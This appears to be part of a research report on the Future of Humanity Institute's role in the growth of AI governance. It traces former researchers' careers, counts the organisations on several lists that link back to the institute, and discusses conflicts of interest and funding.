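|---|---|
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Remco Zwetsloot |
| Institute for Law & AI | Cullen O'Keefe |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | None identified |
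| Concordia AI | Brian Tse |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Robert Trager |
| AVERI | Miles Brundage |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Nick Bostrom |

Brundage and Bostrom certainly held posts at FHI. Bostrom directed it from beginning to end, and FHI's *US IARPA Director Jason Matheny visits* appeared beside an announcement that FHI had hired Brundage for its Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. Their role in founding the newer organizations still needs confirming.

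Zwetsloot had close ties to the group at Oxford. In 2021, he, Dafoe and others published a survey of 524 AI researchers' immigration preferences. Garfinkel also listed one of Zwetsloot's CSET papers, on American visa restrictions for Chinese students, among work by GovAI's affiliates. If Zwetsloot's affiliation began only after GovAI left Oxford, it would not be an FHI affiliation.

O'Keefe and nine others wrote a research agenda that the Legal Priorities Project, later the Institute for Law & AI, published in January 2021. He was already known at FHI for his work on the windfall clause, but helping to write the agenda does not make him a founder of the project. Trager wrote a paper with Dafoe in 2021 about whether countries are better off when attack is easier than defence, but working together does not show that Trager had a post at FHI.

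People from FHI contributed a great deal to a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, but that doesn't show that they founded the centre. The centre published the report, *Future Proof*, in June 2021, on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks. Six of the eleven authors had worked at FHI, including Toby Ord and Markus Anderljung, and the British government's paymaster general mentioned the report favourably in a speech.

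A shared funder can also make organizations look more closely related than they are. Open Philanthropy ran its own fellowship in Washington for people who wanted to work on AI or biotechnology policy. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* explains how it worked in 2023:

1. Fellows for think tanks and the executive branch trained part-time for about ten weeks, while keeping their jobs or continuing their degrees.
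2. They then had two months to find an office that would accept them. Open Philanthropy gave them advice and introductions, but the final decision belonged to the office.
3. They worked there full-time for six months or a year, with a possible extension. The standard pay was $70,000 for junior fellows and $105,000 for the others.

Open Philanthropy directly ran a fellowship, since closed, that helped people with interests much like those of FHI's researchers get policy jobs. The only link to FHI that is clear from its design is a shared donor. All 15 finalists in its first year found places. People going to Congress followed a different schedule.

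The table below gives the origins of the five organizations with documented connections to FHI.

| Organization | Began | Founders or first director | Connection with FHI | First funder | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn; first director Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Ó hÉigeartaigh was FHI's administrator | Not given | Founder link through the first director |
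| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2016 | Cambridge, with three partner universities | Oxford was a partner | Leverhulme Trust | Partnership |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 2019 | Jason Matheny | Research associate, 2009–2010 | Open Philanthropy, $55m | Founder link, but a weak one; also a funding link |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | By the end of 2021 | Not given | Allan Dafoe led the paper behind it while at FHI | Unnamed donor, $15m | Research paper |
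| AI Objectives Institute | By November 2021 | Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg | Research associate; researcher until 2024 | Not given | Founder link |

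## Where did the institute's AI governance researchers go?

The best-known researchers to leave the AI governance group at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) went to AI companies and the British government. They are a poor guide to where the others went, because people with less prominent jobs are harder to find and accounts of the institute seldom mention them. To reduce this problem, the table covers a fixed list of nine people, all named in Sandberg's history of FHI in a photograph of the Governance of AI Program, which began in 2017. It gives the latest documented post for each.

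| Person | Latest documented post | Date | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Senior director of frontier strategy and governance, Google DeepMind | April 2026 | AI company |
| Jade Leung | Vice-Chair of the UK AI Security Institute; security adviser to the AI Taskforce | September 2026 | Government |
| Ben Garfinkel | Director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 2026 | Non-profit |
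| Nick Bostrom | Director of FHI | April 2024 | University |
| Tanya Singh | Senior operations post at FHI | June 2022 | University |
| Baobao Zhang | Governance of AI Program | Later post not traced | University |
| Carrick Flynn | Governance of AI Program | Later post not traced | University |
| Roxanne Heston | Governance of AI Program | Later post not traced | University |
| Laura Pomarius | Governance of AI Program | Later post not traced | University |

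Only three of the nine have a documented post outside FHI, each with a different kind of employer. Singh left FHI after five years. Bostrom stayed until the institute closed. When Ough spoke to him in 2024, he was publicizing a new book, *Deep Utopia*, and had no intention of leaving the field. Ough doesn't name a new employer for him.

The count is therefore weak evidence of which route was most common. The number who now work at an AI company could be anything from one to seven, depending on what became of the other six. Seniority probably also affects who can be traced. Dafoe directed the group, Leung was its head of research and partnerships, and Garfinkel later succeeded Dafoe. Organizations publish biographies of their leaders, so junior researchers and administrators are harder to trace.

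Counting only each researcher's latest post also leaves out earlier jobs. Leung worked at OpenAI before she joined the government, so at least two of the nine have worked at an AI company. Four of the nine (Dafoe, Garfinkel, Leung and Flynn) were among the six people who proposed the windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise to share any enormous profits. By 2022, at least two of the six worked for companies that might one day earn such profits.

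Nine people would be too few to show where FHI's AI governance researchers went, even if all of them could be traced. If three of the nine had gone to AI companies, and the nine were a random sample of everyone who worked on AI governance at FHI, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 70%. But the people in a group photograph are not a random sample. Miles Brundage, who worked at FHI in 2017, is missing from the picture, as are most of the people who came through the training schemes that began in 2018. Singh, who is in it, worked in operations. There is also no comparison group, so the nine careers cannot show what these people would have done without FHI.

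### Why so many people left early

Sandberg explains that FHI's two- or three-year contracts let it take a chance on people who might not suit the institute. He thinks the contracts also attracted people who loved the work and put off careerists. They may also have put off people who could not afford an insecure job.

Sandberg estimated that perhaps 30% of people were offered a contract extension. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak. If all of them had been on contracts of two or three years, between 13 and 20 contracts would have ended each year. If 30% of those had been extended, about 9 to 14 people would have left annually. The real number was probably lower, because Bostrom, Sandberg, Ord and some others stayed much longer. But even half that rate would produce dozens of alumni within a decade.

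Sandberg's 30% is a guess, and it does not measure the share of people who were good enough to stay. He does not say how many of the others wanted an extension. Some had probably found better jobs, and from 2020 the hiring freeze would have made extensions harder to arrange.

The documented stays varied in length more than the standard contract would suggest. Brundage was at FHI for two years, Leung for about three, Dafoe for about four and Singh for five.

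Departures from the two training schemes were different because everyone's place had an end date. FHI started the Research Scholars Programme after finding that many job applicants were too absorbed in narrow topics and had little interest in connecting their work with other people's. Ough calls the two-year programme "a revolving door of young talent". Two of the scholars worked with Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher at FHI, on a test of whether AI systems give truthful answers. Major developers still use the test.

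The doctoral scholarships went to Oxford students whose work was close to FHI's. These students came from nearly every part of the university, including law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. A law student could finish a doctorate with FHI's support and then look for a job in law or policy, but anyone outside philosophy was unlikely to move into a senior post at FHI. This was a particular problem for AI governance, which needed political scientists, lawyers and economists.

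Because FHI employed researchers on short contracts, it had many alumni by the time AI companies and governments began hiring for AI governance work. Such contracts are common in universities, so they alone do not explain why FHI's alumni became prominent in the field.

### Into AI companies

Brundage was one of the first to take this route. He had worked for two years at an American government agency that funds energy research before joining FHI in 2016. He was the lead author of the February 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. His co-authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who were then at OpenAI. When Brundage joined OpenAI as a policy researcher later that year, he had already worked with some of his new colleagues, though the report can't be shown to have got him the job.

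He stayed at OpenAI until 2024, becoming head of policy research and then senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI). When he left, he said he wanted more independence and that neither the AI companies nor the rest of the world was ready for AGI. In March 2025 he publicly praised most of an OpenAI post about its approach to safety, but accused the company of rewriting the history of how it had released its earlier models in a way that put the burden of proof on people with safety concerns. In January 2026 he announced AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of the most advanced AI systems.

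Brundage's career shows that someone can leave a job at an AI company and still criticize the company afterwards. It is harder to know what he could influence while he was there, because much of the discussion inside a company is private. A policy researcher there can see plans that outsiders can't, but the company decides what to do with the researcher's advice.

Leung joined OpenAI in 2021, the same year Dafoe went to DeepMind. Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) lists her at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, starting as a governance and policy adviser and also serving as governance lead. Dafoe has stayed at DeepMind much longer.

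FHI's technical researchers went to AI companies too. Jan Leike worked at FHI and then helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. He later became head of alignment at OpenAI, working to make AI systems behave as intended, and then moved to Anthropic. He was not part of the governance group, although he wrote a paper with Dafoe and others about requiring AI researchers to discuss the wider effects of their work. Including people like Leike would raise a count of FHI alumni at AI companies, but he was hired for a different kind of expertise than the governance researchers.

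Pay may have been one reason to leave, though none of the researchers described here has given it as the reason for moving. According to Ough, FHI had generous donors, but new staff had to fit into Oxford's pay scales, and some of its administrators could have earned far more in business. An AI company could also offer researchers access to the systems they were studying and to the people who decided when to release those systems.

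### Into government

Leung has gone furthest in government. After studying at Auckland, Cambridge and Oxford, where she took a doctorate in AI governance, she was GovAI's head of research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020, according to BusinessCloud, a British business news site. The group did not yet have that name in 2017. According to GovAI's *Jade Leung*, she helped found it, although the centre's history lists Dafoe as the only founder.

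Jade Leung left OpenAI in 2023 and became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, and divided her time between the two jobs. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* states that she would answer to both the prime minister and the technology secretary.

The Cabinet Office announced on 23 September 2026 that Jade Leung would give up both full-time posts at the end of the month because of personal circumstances (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She would continue to advise the government as the AI Security Institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to its AI Taskforce, and would become a part-time visiting fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

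The announcement credits Leung with a leading role in setting up the AI Security Institute and building its technical research. Governments tend to praise senior people who step down, so the praise is weaker evidence of her influence than the posts she held. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million, several times what GovAI spent in 2025. Its chief technology officer has a say in far more research than anyone in FHI's governance group did.

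Researchers did not always go directly from FHI to government. She spent two years at OpenAI in between. When the AI Security Institute introduced its leaders, it mentioned her time at OpenAI and her role as the prime minister's adviser, but not FHI or GovAI. The government may have valued her experience at a leading AI company more than her earlier research, or it may have expected more readers to recognize OpenAI's name.

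According to the same page, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Leading a team at Oxford does not in itself connect either man to FHI, which was a small part of the university.

Sandberg writes that several of FHI's junior researchers went on secondment to the government to advise on technology policy, working there temporarily while keeping their jobs at the institute. He does not name them or say how many stayed. FHI staff also met politicians without changing jobs. The British parliament invited eight of them to speak, including Dafoe, Ord and Bostrom, and Dafoe addressed the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Such contacts could make a later move into government easier.

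### Research posts and politics

Garfinkel is the only one of the nine known to have stayed with the governance group throughout its move out of Oxford. He went from researching AI governance at FHI to running an AI governance organization of 40 people, with its own board, offices and fundraising.

After FHI closed, Ord, Eric Drexler and Sandberg continued much the same work without moving to a company or a government. Ord stayed at the University of Oxford. According to Ough, he moved to the Oxford Martin School, where he works on AI governance. The school had provided FHI's first funding. Drexler, who had worked on nanotechnology before coming to FHI, also continues to work on AI governance and strategy. In a 2019 report for the institute, he argued that advanced AI might take the form of many specialized services rather than a single system with its own goals. Sandberg joined the Mimir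 Center for Long Term Futures Research.

Zhang and Jeffrey Ding, who both worked on governance at FHI, are probably academics now, though their current university posts need confirming. Zhang co-wrote the 2017 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. Ding wrote the 2018 report on China's AI strategy and has been on GovAI's board since 2024. Their work fit easily into university departments, since survey research and Chinese policy are established subjects with their own methods. A researcher whose main subject was the arrival of superintelligence would have had more trouble finding a department.

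Electoral politics may have been a fourth route. Flynn is reported to have stood for the US Congress in 2022, but this also needs confirming. That would be unusual among FHI's alumni, most of whom have tried to influence policy by advising the people in power.

### When people move between companies and government

A government that wants to test advanced AI needs people who know how companies build it, and most such people have worked at those companies. This creates a conflict of interest. Former employees may be too lenient with their old colleagues, or may hope to return to a well-paid job. They may also have confidential information about one company that would be useful when dealing with another.

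Leung's case shows the conflict clearly. She led governance work at OpenAI until 2023 and then joined an institute that tests leading AI systems before their release. That institute is a research organization rather than a regulator, but its findings inform ministers and can affect a company's reputation. There is no sign that she favoured OpenAI. In announcing her new roles, the Cabinet Office did not explain how the government handled the conflict or whether she has to stay out of any decisions. The government may have made private arrangements, as employers often do, but the public can't judge those.

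GovAI listed Leung as an affiliate while she held both government posts. Her GovAI page features two papers, one on regulating the most advanced AI and one on testing AI systems for extreme risks. Affiliates usually have a loose connection to GovAI, but GovAI has also lent staff to the AI Security Institute and done joint research with it, so the two organizations are not entirely independent.

The AI Security Institute gets early access to new models by working closely with the companies that make them. Even an official who had never worked for an AI company would therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

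Moving from government to a company can cause more trouble. For example, Leung's predecessor, Matt Clifford, who has no known connection with FHI, stepped down as the prime minister's AI adviser in the summer of 2025 and later accepted a job at Anthropic. He intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI.

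Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, objected in a letter to the AI minister on 4 September 2026. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and described the new job as global lobbying. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing, and how it would keep Anthropic from getting commercially valuable information that Clifford learned at ARIA.

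She also asked whether any conflict of interest would be serious enough that a person had to give up one of the jobs rather than stay out of certain decisions. GovAI had faced much the same question when Dafoe joined DeepMind in 2021. Staying out of certain decisions would do little in Clifford's case, because the chair of an organization that funds a great deal of AI research also helps set its general direction.

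Brundage left OpenAI before he announced AVERI, his non-profit for outside audits. His years at OpenAI should help him know what to look for. He is more independent than an auditor on a company's payroll, though he may still have loyalties to OpenAI or a financial interest in it. An auditor's independence also depends on who pays for the audit and who is allowed to publish the results.

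## What share of AI governance organizations can be traced to the institute?

On three lists of AI governance organizations, the share with a documented link to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) ranges from zero to about 9%, depending on the list and on what counts as a link. If every unconfirmed link were real, the highest figure would double to 18%. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the only FHI spin-out on any of the lists.

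These percentages come from a small count made for this report, because there seems to be no published count or network study that sorts AI governance organizations by origin. A few works have mapped the field in other ways.

### Existing maps of the field

Two studies use co-authorship. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) connects two researchers if they have written a paper together, and connects them more closely if they have written several. Its author network leaves out people with only one paper, which removes more than three-quarters of the authors and leaves 4,564. Such a network can show whether safety and ethics researchers work together, but not who founded an organization, and it misses founders who don't publish. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's move from FHI's administration to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), for example,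 might not have appeared in a network of papers.

*What holds AI safety together?* applies the method to institutions, using 200 papers on AI safety. If a paper has *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another, the connection between the two has a strength of ln(1 + *ab*). One author from each gives about 0.7, while three from one and four from the other give about 2.6. Much of the network is connected by authors with several affiliations, most of whom changed institutions in mid-career. This is a reason to take staff links seriously, but a joint paper by GovAI and RAND would strengthen their connection even if nobody at RAND had ever worked at FHI.

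In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of the organizations and donors concerned with extreme risks from AI, Campos and Schiff treat FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as the sector's two pioneers. (They date FHI to 2003, two years too early.) MIRI began in 2000 and turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, the year FHI opened. Bostrom had been discussing such subjects with MIRI's members on mailing lists for more than a decade before he published *Superintelligence*. Someone who learned about AI risk in those years may therefore have been influenced as much by MIRI as by FHI, so tracing AI governance organizations to FHI alone would be misleading.

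Sandberg also concedes in his history of FHI that the institute was not the only early actor on many of its topics, and that outside associates often did most of the work of building the field.

A newer project, *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, sorts American organizations and individuals into twelve groups, including AI companies, unions, investors and government offices. It lists GovAI among the think tanks, and the AI Now Institute among groups that work on ethics, bias and rights. The project aims to show who is working on what and where they stand on policy, so it doesn't record where organizations came from either.

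### What belongs to the sector

For this count, an AI governance organization is any organization, or distinct unit of a larger one, that does research, gives advice or campaigns on the rules and institutions for AI. It can be concerned with any kind of harm, so the count includes both a group that worries about human extinction and one that takes a government to court over a discriminatory welfare algorithm. The count excludes AI companies, donors, and laboratories that do only technical research.

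This definition is broad, and a narrower one would give FHI a larger share. Campos and Schiff separate the AI ethics movement, which concentrates on discrimination, transparency and power, from the movement concerned with extreme risks, to which FHI belonged. They admit that the division is too neat, since people on both sides care about privacy, misinformation, lost jobs and independent audits. Leaving out the ethics groups would be circular, because it would define AI governance as the part FHI focused on and then use that definition to measure FHI's importance.

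*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) drew the boundary more widely still. To study American policy papers, it tracked 27 think tanks, policy institutes and academic centres, nine civil society groups and associations, and six companies and consultancies, including McKinsey and Google AI. (These add up to 42, although the report gives the total as 36.) Consultancies can influence AI policy, but including firms like McKinsey would make FHI's share look small merely by enlarging the total.

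### Three lists and a check

Choosing organizations one at a time could easily produce almost any answer, so the count uses lists that other people compiled for their own purposes. It keeps every entry at first, even those that don't fit the definition well.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 46 organizations from academia and civil society that were due to attend the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The event was small and invitation-only. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, who helped to plan it, expected about 100 people in all. The UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) describes the summit's subject as the risks of AI, especially the most advanced systems. GovAI studies these risks, so the choice of subject favours organizations with FHI's interests. The list also contains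 many large institutions that do only a little work on AI, including twelve whole universities, which lowers the percentage that can be traced to FHI.

**The safety map.** *Map of AI Safety v2* introduced a new version of a directory already popular among people who work on AI safety. The directory sorts organizations, programmes and projects into 16 categories, and an entry can belong to several. On 25 March 2026, 45 entries had the governance label. In *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, the website that hosts the map describes its lists as focused on preventing human extinction from AI. Of the three lists, this one should be the most favourable to FHI, because its compilers were looking for organizations that share FHI's main concern. The governance label is also broad, covering a Buddhist initiative and an online discussion forum as well as government institutes and think tanks.

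The European AI & Society Fund supported 60 organizations and 14 individual fellows across 27 countries in 2025, with money from 17 partners. More than half of the organizations work on social or environmental justice. The fund's early backers included the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, Luminate and the Mozilla Foundation, according to the King Baudouin Foundation. None of those four was among FHI's main funders. The fund exists to support public interest groups against the power of large technology companies, so using its grantees as a sample would understate the share of organizations linked to FHI, much as using the safety map would overstate it.

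The European AI & Society Fund doesn't seem to publish the names of all 60 recipients in one place. Its *Grantee Database* shows nine grants from January 2026, and other pages on its website name ten more recipients, which makes 19. The number 60 is also uncertain, because the annual report gives it for 2025, whereas the fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* gives "more than 60" for the past five years combined.

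A fourth list serves as a check on the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of the risks of advanced AI, names 30 civil society organizations among its reviewers. They are more geographically varied than the think tanks that usually dominate such lists, and include some from Africa, India, Israel, Turkey, Australia and New Zealand. The report is not entirely independent of GovAI, because GovAI staff helped write the 2025 edition and Stephen Clare, the lead writer of one edition, is a GovAI affiliate.

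### The rules and the organizations they pick out

The first threshold counts only spin-outs from FHI. The second adds founder links, and the third adds staff links. An organization has a staff link if at least one former FHI person held a senior post there at any time between 2023 and 2026. This is a low bar, since it treats an organization with thousands of employees as linked to FHI because of one of them.

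Shared funding, joint research, and an affiliation with GovAI that began after it left Oxford don't count at any threshold. The University of Oxford is on the summit list, but it doesn't count as an offshoot of FHI, which was still part of the university at the time. A case is unclear when there is some reason to suspect a link but no good evidence that the person concerned held an FHI post or founded the organization.

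The table lists every organization that the rules pick out, with the unclear cases at the bottom.

| Organization | Where it appears | Possible or documented link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Summit, map, reviewers | Part of FHI until 2021 | Spin-out |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Map | Founding director Jason Matheny was an FHI research associate | Founder link |
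| RAND | Summit, map, reviewers | Matheny was its president in 2025 | Staff link |
| UK AI Security Institute | Map | Jade Leung was its chief technology officer | Staff link |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Summit, map, reviewers | Published a report by FHI authors; no FHI founder identified | Unclear |
| Concordia AI | Summit | Brian Tse's FHI connection is unconfirmed | Unclear |
| Institute for Law & AI | Map, reviewers | Cullen O'Keefe's role as a founder is unconfirmed | Unclear |
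| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Map | Robert Trager wrote with Allan Dafoe, but may not have held an FHI post | Unclear |
| Intelligence Rising | Map | The game began at a session at FHI, led by a CSER researcher | Unclear |

None of the 19 European grantees appears in the table or has a documented link to FHI. They include the European consumer organization BEUC, the digital rights network EDRi, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a Croatian trade union and an association of autistic people.

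The next table gives the count for each list. Each column includes the organizations in the columns to its left. The rows in italics show how the counts change when a list's boundaries are drawn differently.

| List | Entries | Spin-outs | With founder links | With staff links | With unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 46 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 2 (4%) | 4 (9%) |
| *Summit, without whole universities* | 34 | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) | 4 (12%) |
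| Safety map, governance label | 45 | 1 (2%) | 2 (4%) | 4 (9%) | 8 (18%) |
| *Map, governance as the only label* | 24 | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) | 4 (17%) | 6 (25%) |
| *Map, governance or strategy label* | 64 | 1 (2%) | 3 (5%) | 5 (8%) | 9 (14%) |
| European grantees, those named | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewers of the 2026 report | 30 | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) | 2 (7%) | 4 (13%) |

The four lists together name roughly 120 different organizations. Four of these have a documented link to FHI and five are unclear.

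### How much the answer depends on the choices

The threshold matters most on the safety map, where loosening it from spin-outs to staff links raises the count from one to four. Two of those four, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute, would exist in much the same form if FHI had never opened, and CSET's founder link rests on Matheny's brief affiliation with FHI. A reader who wanted strong evidence that an organization came out of FHI could reasonably count only GovAI, which would make the share 2% or 3% on every list except the European one.

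Loosening the rules further soon gives strange results. GovAI's affiliates include Malcolm Murray, the head of research at SaferAI, a French non-profit on both the map and the reviewers' list, and Andrew Sutton, a visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. If an affiliation with GovAI were enough, the map's share would rise from 9% to 13%, but there is no sign that Murray or Sutton ever worked at FHI. A slightly looser rule would include every organization that has hired one of GovAI's fellows. That would make the AI Now Institute a descendant of FHI, although it belongs to the AI ethics movement.

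The share also depends on which organizations the lists count as governance. The map's 45 governance entries leave out some organizations with founders from FHI because its compilers labeled them differently: CSER as strategy, the AI Objectives Institute as technical research, and the Cooperative AI Foundation as funding. The foundation's research director, Lewis Hammond, was at FHI when it closed. Former FHI researcher Owain Evans leads TruthfulAI, which does technical work rather than governance.

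Adding the entries labelled strategy brings in CSER, but also 18 organizations with no documented FHI founder or senior staff, so the share hardly changes. Keeping only the 24 entries whose sole label is governance nearly doubles the share, to 17%, because it removes 21 organizations but none of the four linked to FHI. Those four are CSET, GovAI, RAND and the AI Security Institute, all large specialist bodies, while the entries removed include forums and small projects.

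The summit list shows the same effect. About ten of its entries are organizations mainly concerned with the policy or risks of AI, or with extreme risks in general:

- Ada Lovelace Institute
- AI Now Institute
- Algorithmic Justice League
- Centre for AI Safety
- Centre for Long-Term Resilience
- Centre for the Governance of AI
- Collective Intelligence Project
- Concordia AI
- Future of Life Institute
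- Partnership on AI

One of these ten is a spin-out from FHI and two more are unclear, so the share is between 10% and 30%. That is much higher than 2%, but it is based on one confirmed case and on a selection made after seeing the names. Dropping one organization from the ten, or adding three, would change the share noticeably.

The 19 named European grantees are too few to show that the true share is close to zero. If they were a random sample from a very large group, finding no links among them would only rule out a share above about 15%, at 95% confidence. They are not a random sample, because the fund chose whom to feature. Still, it seems unlikely that many FHI alumni have gone unnoticed among consumer associations, trade unions and patients' groups.

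A more serious weakness of all the lists is that there is no complete public record of who worked at FHI, and nobody has checked the founders and senior staff of every organization here against one. An organization with an undocumented link therefore counts as unlinked. FHI had dozens of former staff, besides interns and visitors, and a few of them probably hold senior jobs at these organizations without being counted. The figures for documented links are best read as minimums.

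On the list most favourable to FHI, the map's 45 governance entries, a share of a quarter is possible, but a majority is very unlikely. Even if all eight confirmed and unclear cases are genuine, a majority would require 15 of the remaining 37 organizations to have undocumented founders or staff from FHI. A quarter would require four.

### Counting people and money

Counting organizations may understate FHI's importance, because one large organization can do more than ten small ones. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which has the best available staff figures, estimates that 49 organizations working on the non-technical side of AI safety, such as policy and advocacy, had the equivalent of 500 full-time staff, or about ten each. GovAI had 40 staff at the end of 2025. If it is one of the 49, it makes up 2% of the organizations but about 8% of the staff.

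Adding the 63 full-time staff that CSET had at the end of 2023 would raise this to about 21%, but that figure is too high. Many people at CSET work on subjects such as computer chips and Chinese science policy, while the 500 is meant to include only people who work on AI safety. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* guesses what fraction of each organization's staff works on AI safety, and its author accepted a reader's criticism that some of the guesses might be too high. A lower total would increase GovAI's share. Including groups that work on rights or discrimination, which the dataset leaves out, would reduce it.

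The same analysis suggests that FHI's share was once larger. The number of non-technical organizations has grown by about 30% a year since 2010. Working backwards from 49 at that rate gives about 17 in 2021, when GovAI became independent, and about eight in 2018, two of which would have been FHI and CSER. These earlier figures are rough because they come from a fitted curve and growth sped up around 2023. At 30% a year, the field doubles in less than three years, so it will soon include many organizations that no early institute created, however much that institute contributed at the start.

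Budgets are harder to compare, because most organizations on the lists don't publish one for their AI work alone. The European AI & Society Fund raised €10 million from 18 partners in eighteen months to support a community of some 60 organizations. GovAI alone spent roughly as much in 2025. The nine grants in the fund's database total about €1.1 million over two years, and the largest, to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, is €200,000. The fund's *15 new grantees to hold governments, employers and tech companies accountable* describes another round, of €2 million for projects that involve 35 organizations. These groups have other income, and some are large, but few can have anything like GovAI's resources for work on AI.

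Weighting by money would therefore raise FHI's share, but how much would depend heavily on whether staff links count. The AI Security Institute's annual budget is more than three times what GovAI and CSET together have recently had in a year. If Leung's job there is enough to link the whole institute to FHI, then most of the linked money is the British government's, which would be a poor measure of descent. A defensible estimate would count GovAI in full and CSET with reservations, and leave out the AI Security Institute and RAND. It can't be turned into a percentage without budgets for the other organizations, but it would surely be higher than the 2–4% of organizations that GovAI and CSET make up.

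### Where the others came from

Most of the well-known organizations without an FHI founder came out of universities, charities, technology companies or governments. The table gives the usual account of how some of them began.

| Organization | Origin |
|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University in 2017 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, set it up in 2018 |
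| Data & Society | The technology researcher danah boyd founded it in New York in 2014 |
| Partnership on AI | Large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and IBM, started it in 2016 |
| Future of Life Institute | The physicist Max Tegmark and others founded it shortly before 2015 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute |
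| European AI Office | The European Commission created it, and it helps to carry out the EU's AI Act |

Data & Society is not on any of the four lists, so they miss at least one important organization. The Ada Lovelace Institute is on the summit list, the reviewers' list and the European fund's list. The European AI & Society Fund's *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society* (2024) records a grant of €59,032 to Ada Lovelace. Another grant of €80,000 followed in January 2026 for its work in Brussels on putting the AI Act into practice. Ada Lovelace is about as prominent in European AI policy as GovAI, but it has different founders and donors.

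The Partnership on AI had more than 120 partner organizations by the time of *Regulating Reality* (2025), more than the summit list and the map's governance section combined. The partners range from the American Civil Liberties Union to OpenAI, and most are civil society organizations. Many do only a little work on AI, but the total still gives some idea of how many organizations have a stake in the subject without appearing on either list.

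The Future of Life Institute is the hardest of these to separate from FHI. Tegmark and Bostrom wrote a paper in 2005 on estimating the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the Earth, ten years before Tegmark's institute funded FHI researchers. FHI staff took part in its conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017. The two organizations plainly influenced each other. But Tegmark was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with his own reputation, and from 2015 his new institute had its own large donor, Elon Musk, who gave it $10 million.

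## Did the institute cause this growth, or did its funders and the movement around it?

In his history of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Sandberg claims that it "seeded a number of new organizations, fields and topics", but concedes that for many of its topics FHI "was not the only early actor". Neither statement establishes how much of the growth in AI governance would have happened without FHI.

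Links between organizations don't show whether FHI caused this growth. A founder who once worked at FHI might have started the same organization anyway, and Bostrom's book might have given the idea to founders who never worked there. The growth also has three other plausible causes. Open Philanthropy funded FHI and many of the organizations that came after it. The effective altruism movement supplied recruits to FHI and to other organizations. Governments and the public became much more interested in AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

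### The case for FHI

Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse. Its researchers looked for a neglected topic, showed that progress was possible, attracted able people to it, and let it go once it was established. AI governance fits this description well. FHI researchers wrote their model of AI races in 2013, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Open Philanthropy began working on AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested, according to Berger and Oehlsen in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. Open Philanthropy's money therefore can't have prompted the first ideas.

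FHI also made the subject more respectable, an influence that a list of who founded which organization would not show. Sandberg recalls that many of FHI's topics once met with "sneers of derision", and being part of Oxford must have helped. He quotes an unnamed former member who thinks FHI proved that an organization of this kind could exist and gave later ones legitimacy.

If FHI was the main cause, AI governance organizations should have been rare before it took up the subject, and the first ones should have come from people who knew its work. That is roughly true of organizations concerned with extreme risks. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the AI governance programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* that even in 2020, relatively few people in AI governance focused on transformative AI. Open Philanthropy uses that term for AI that changes the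 world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. FHI was one of the few places where someone could work on transformative AI full-time.

FHI does not explain the growth of AI governance as a whole. Data & Society, the Partnership on AI and the AI Now Institute all began between 2014 and 2017, and none has a documented founder from FHI. AI Now opened in the same year as FHI's governance program. The most likely common cause is progress in AI. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI, writes that governance questions became more pressing in the 2010s because of advances in deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. FHI was partly reacting to the same events as everyone else, though it had started thinking about them earlier than most.

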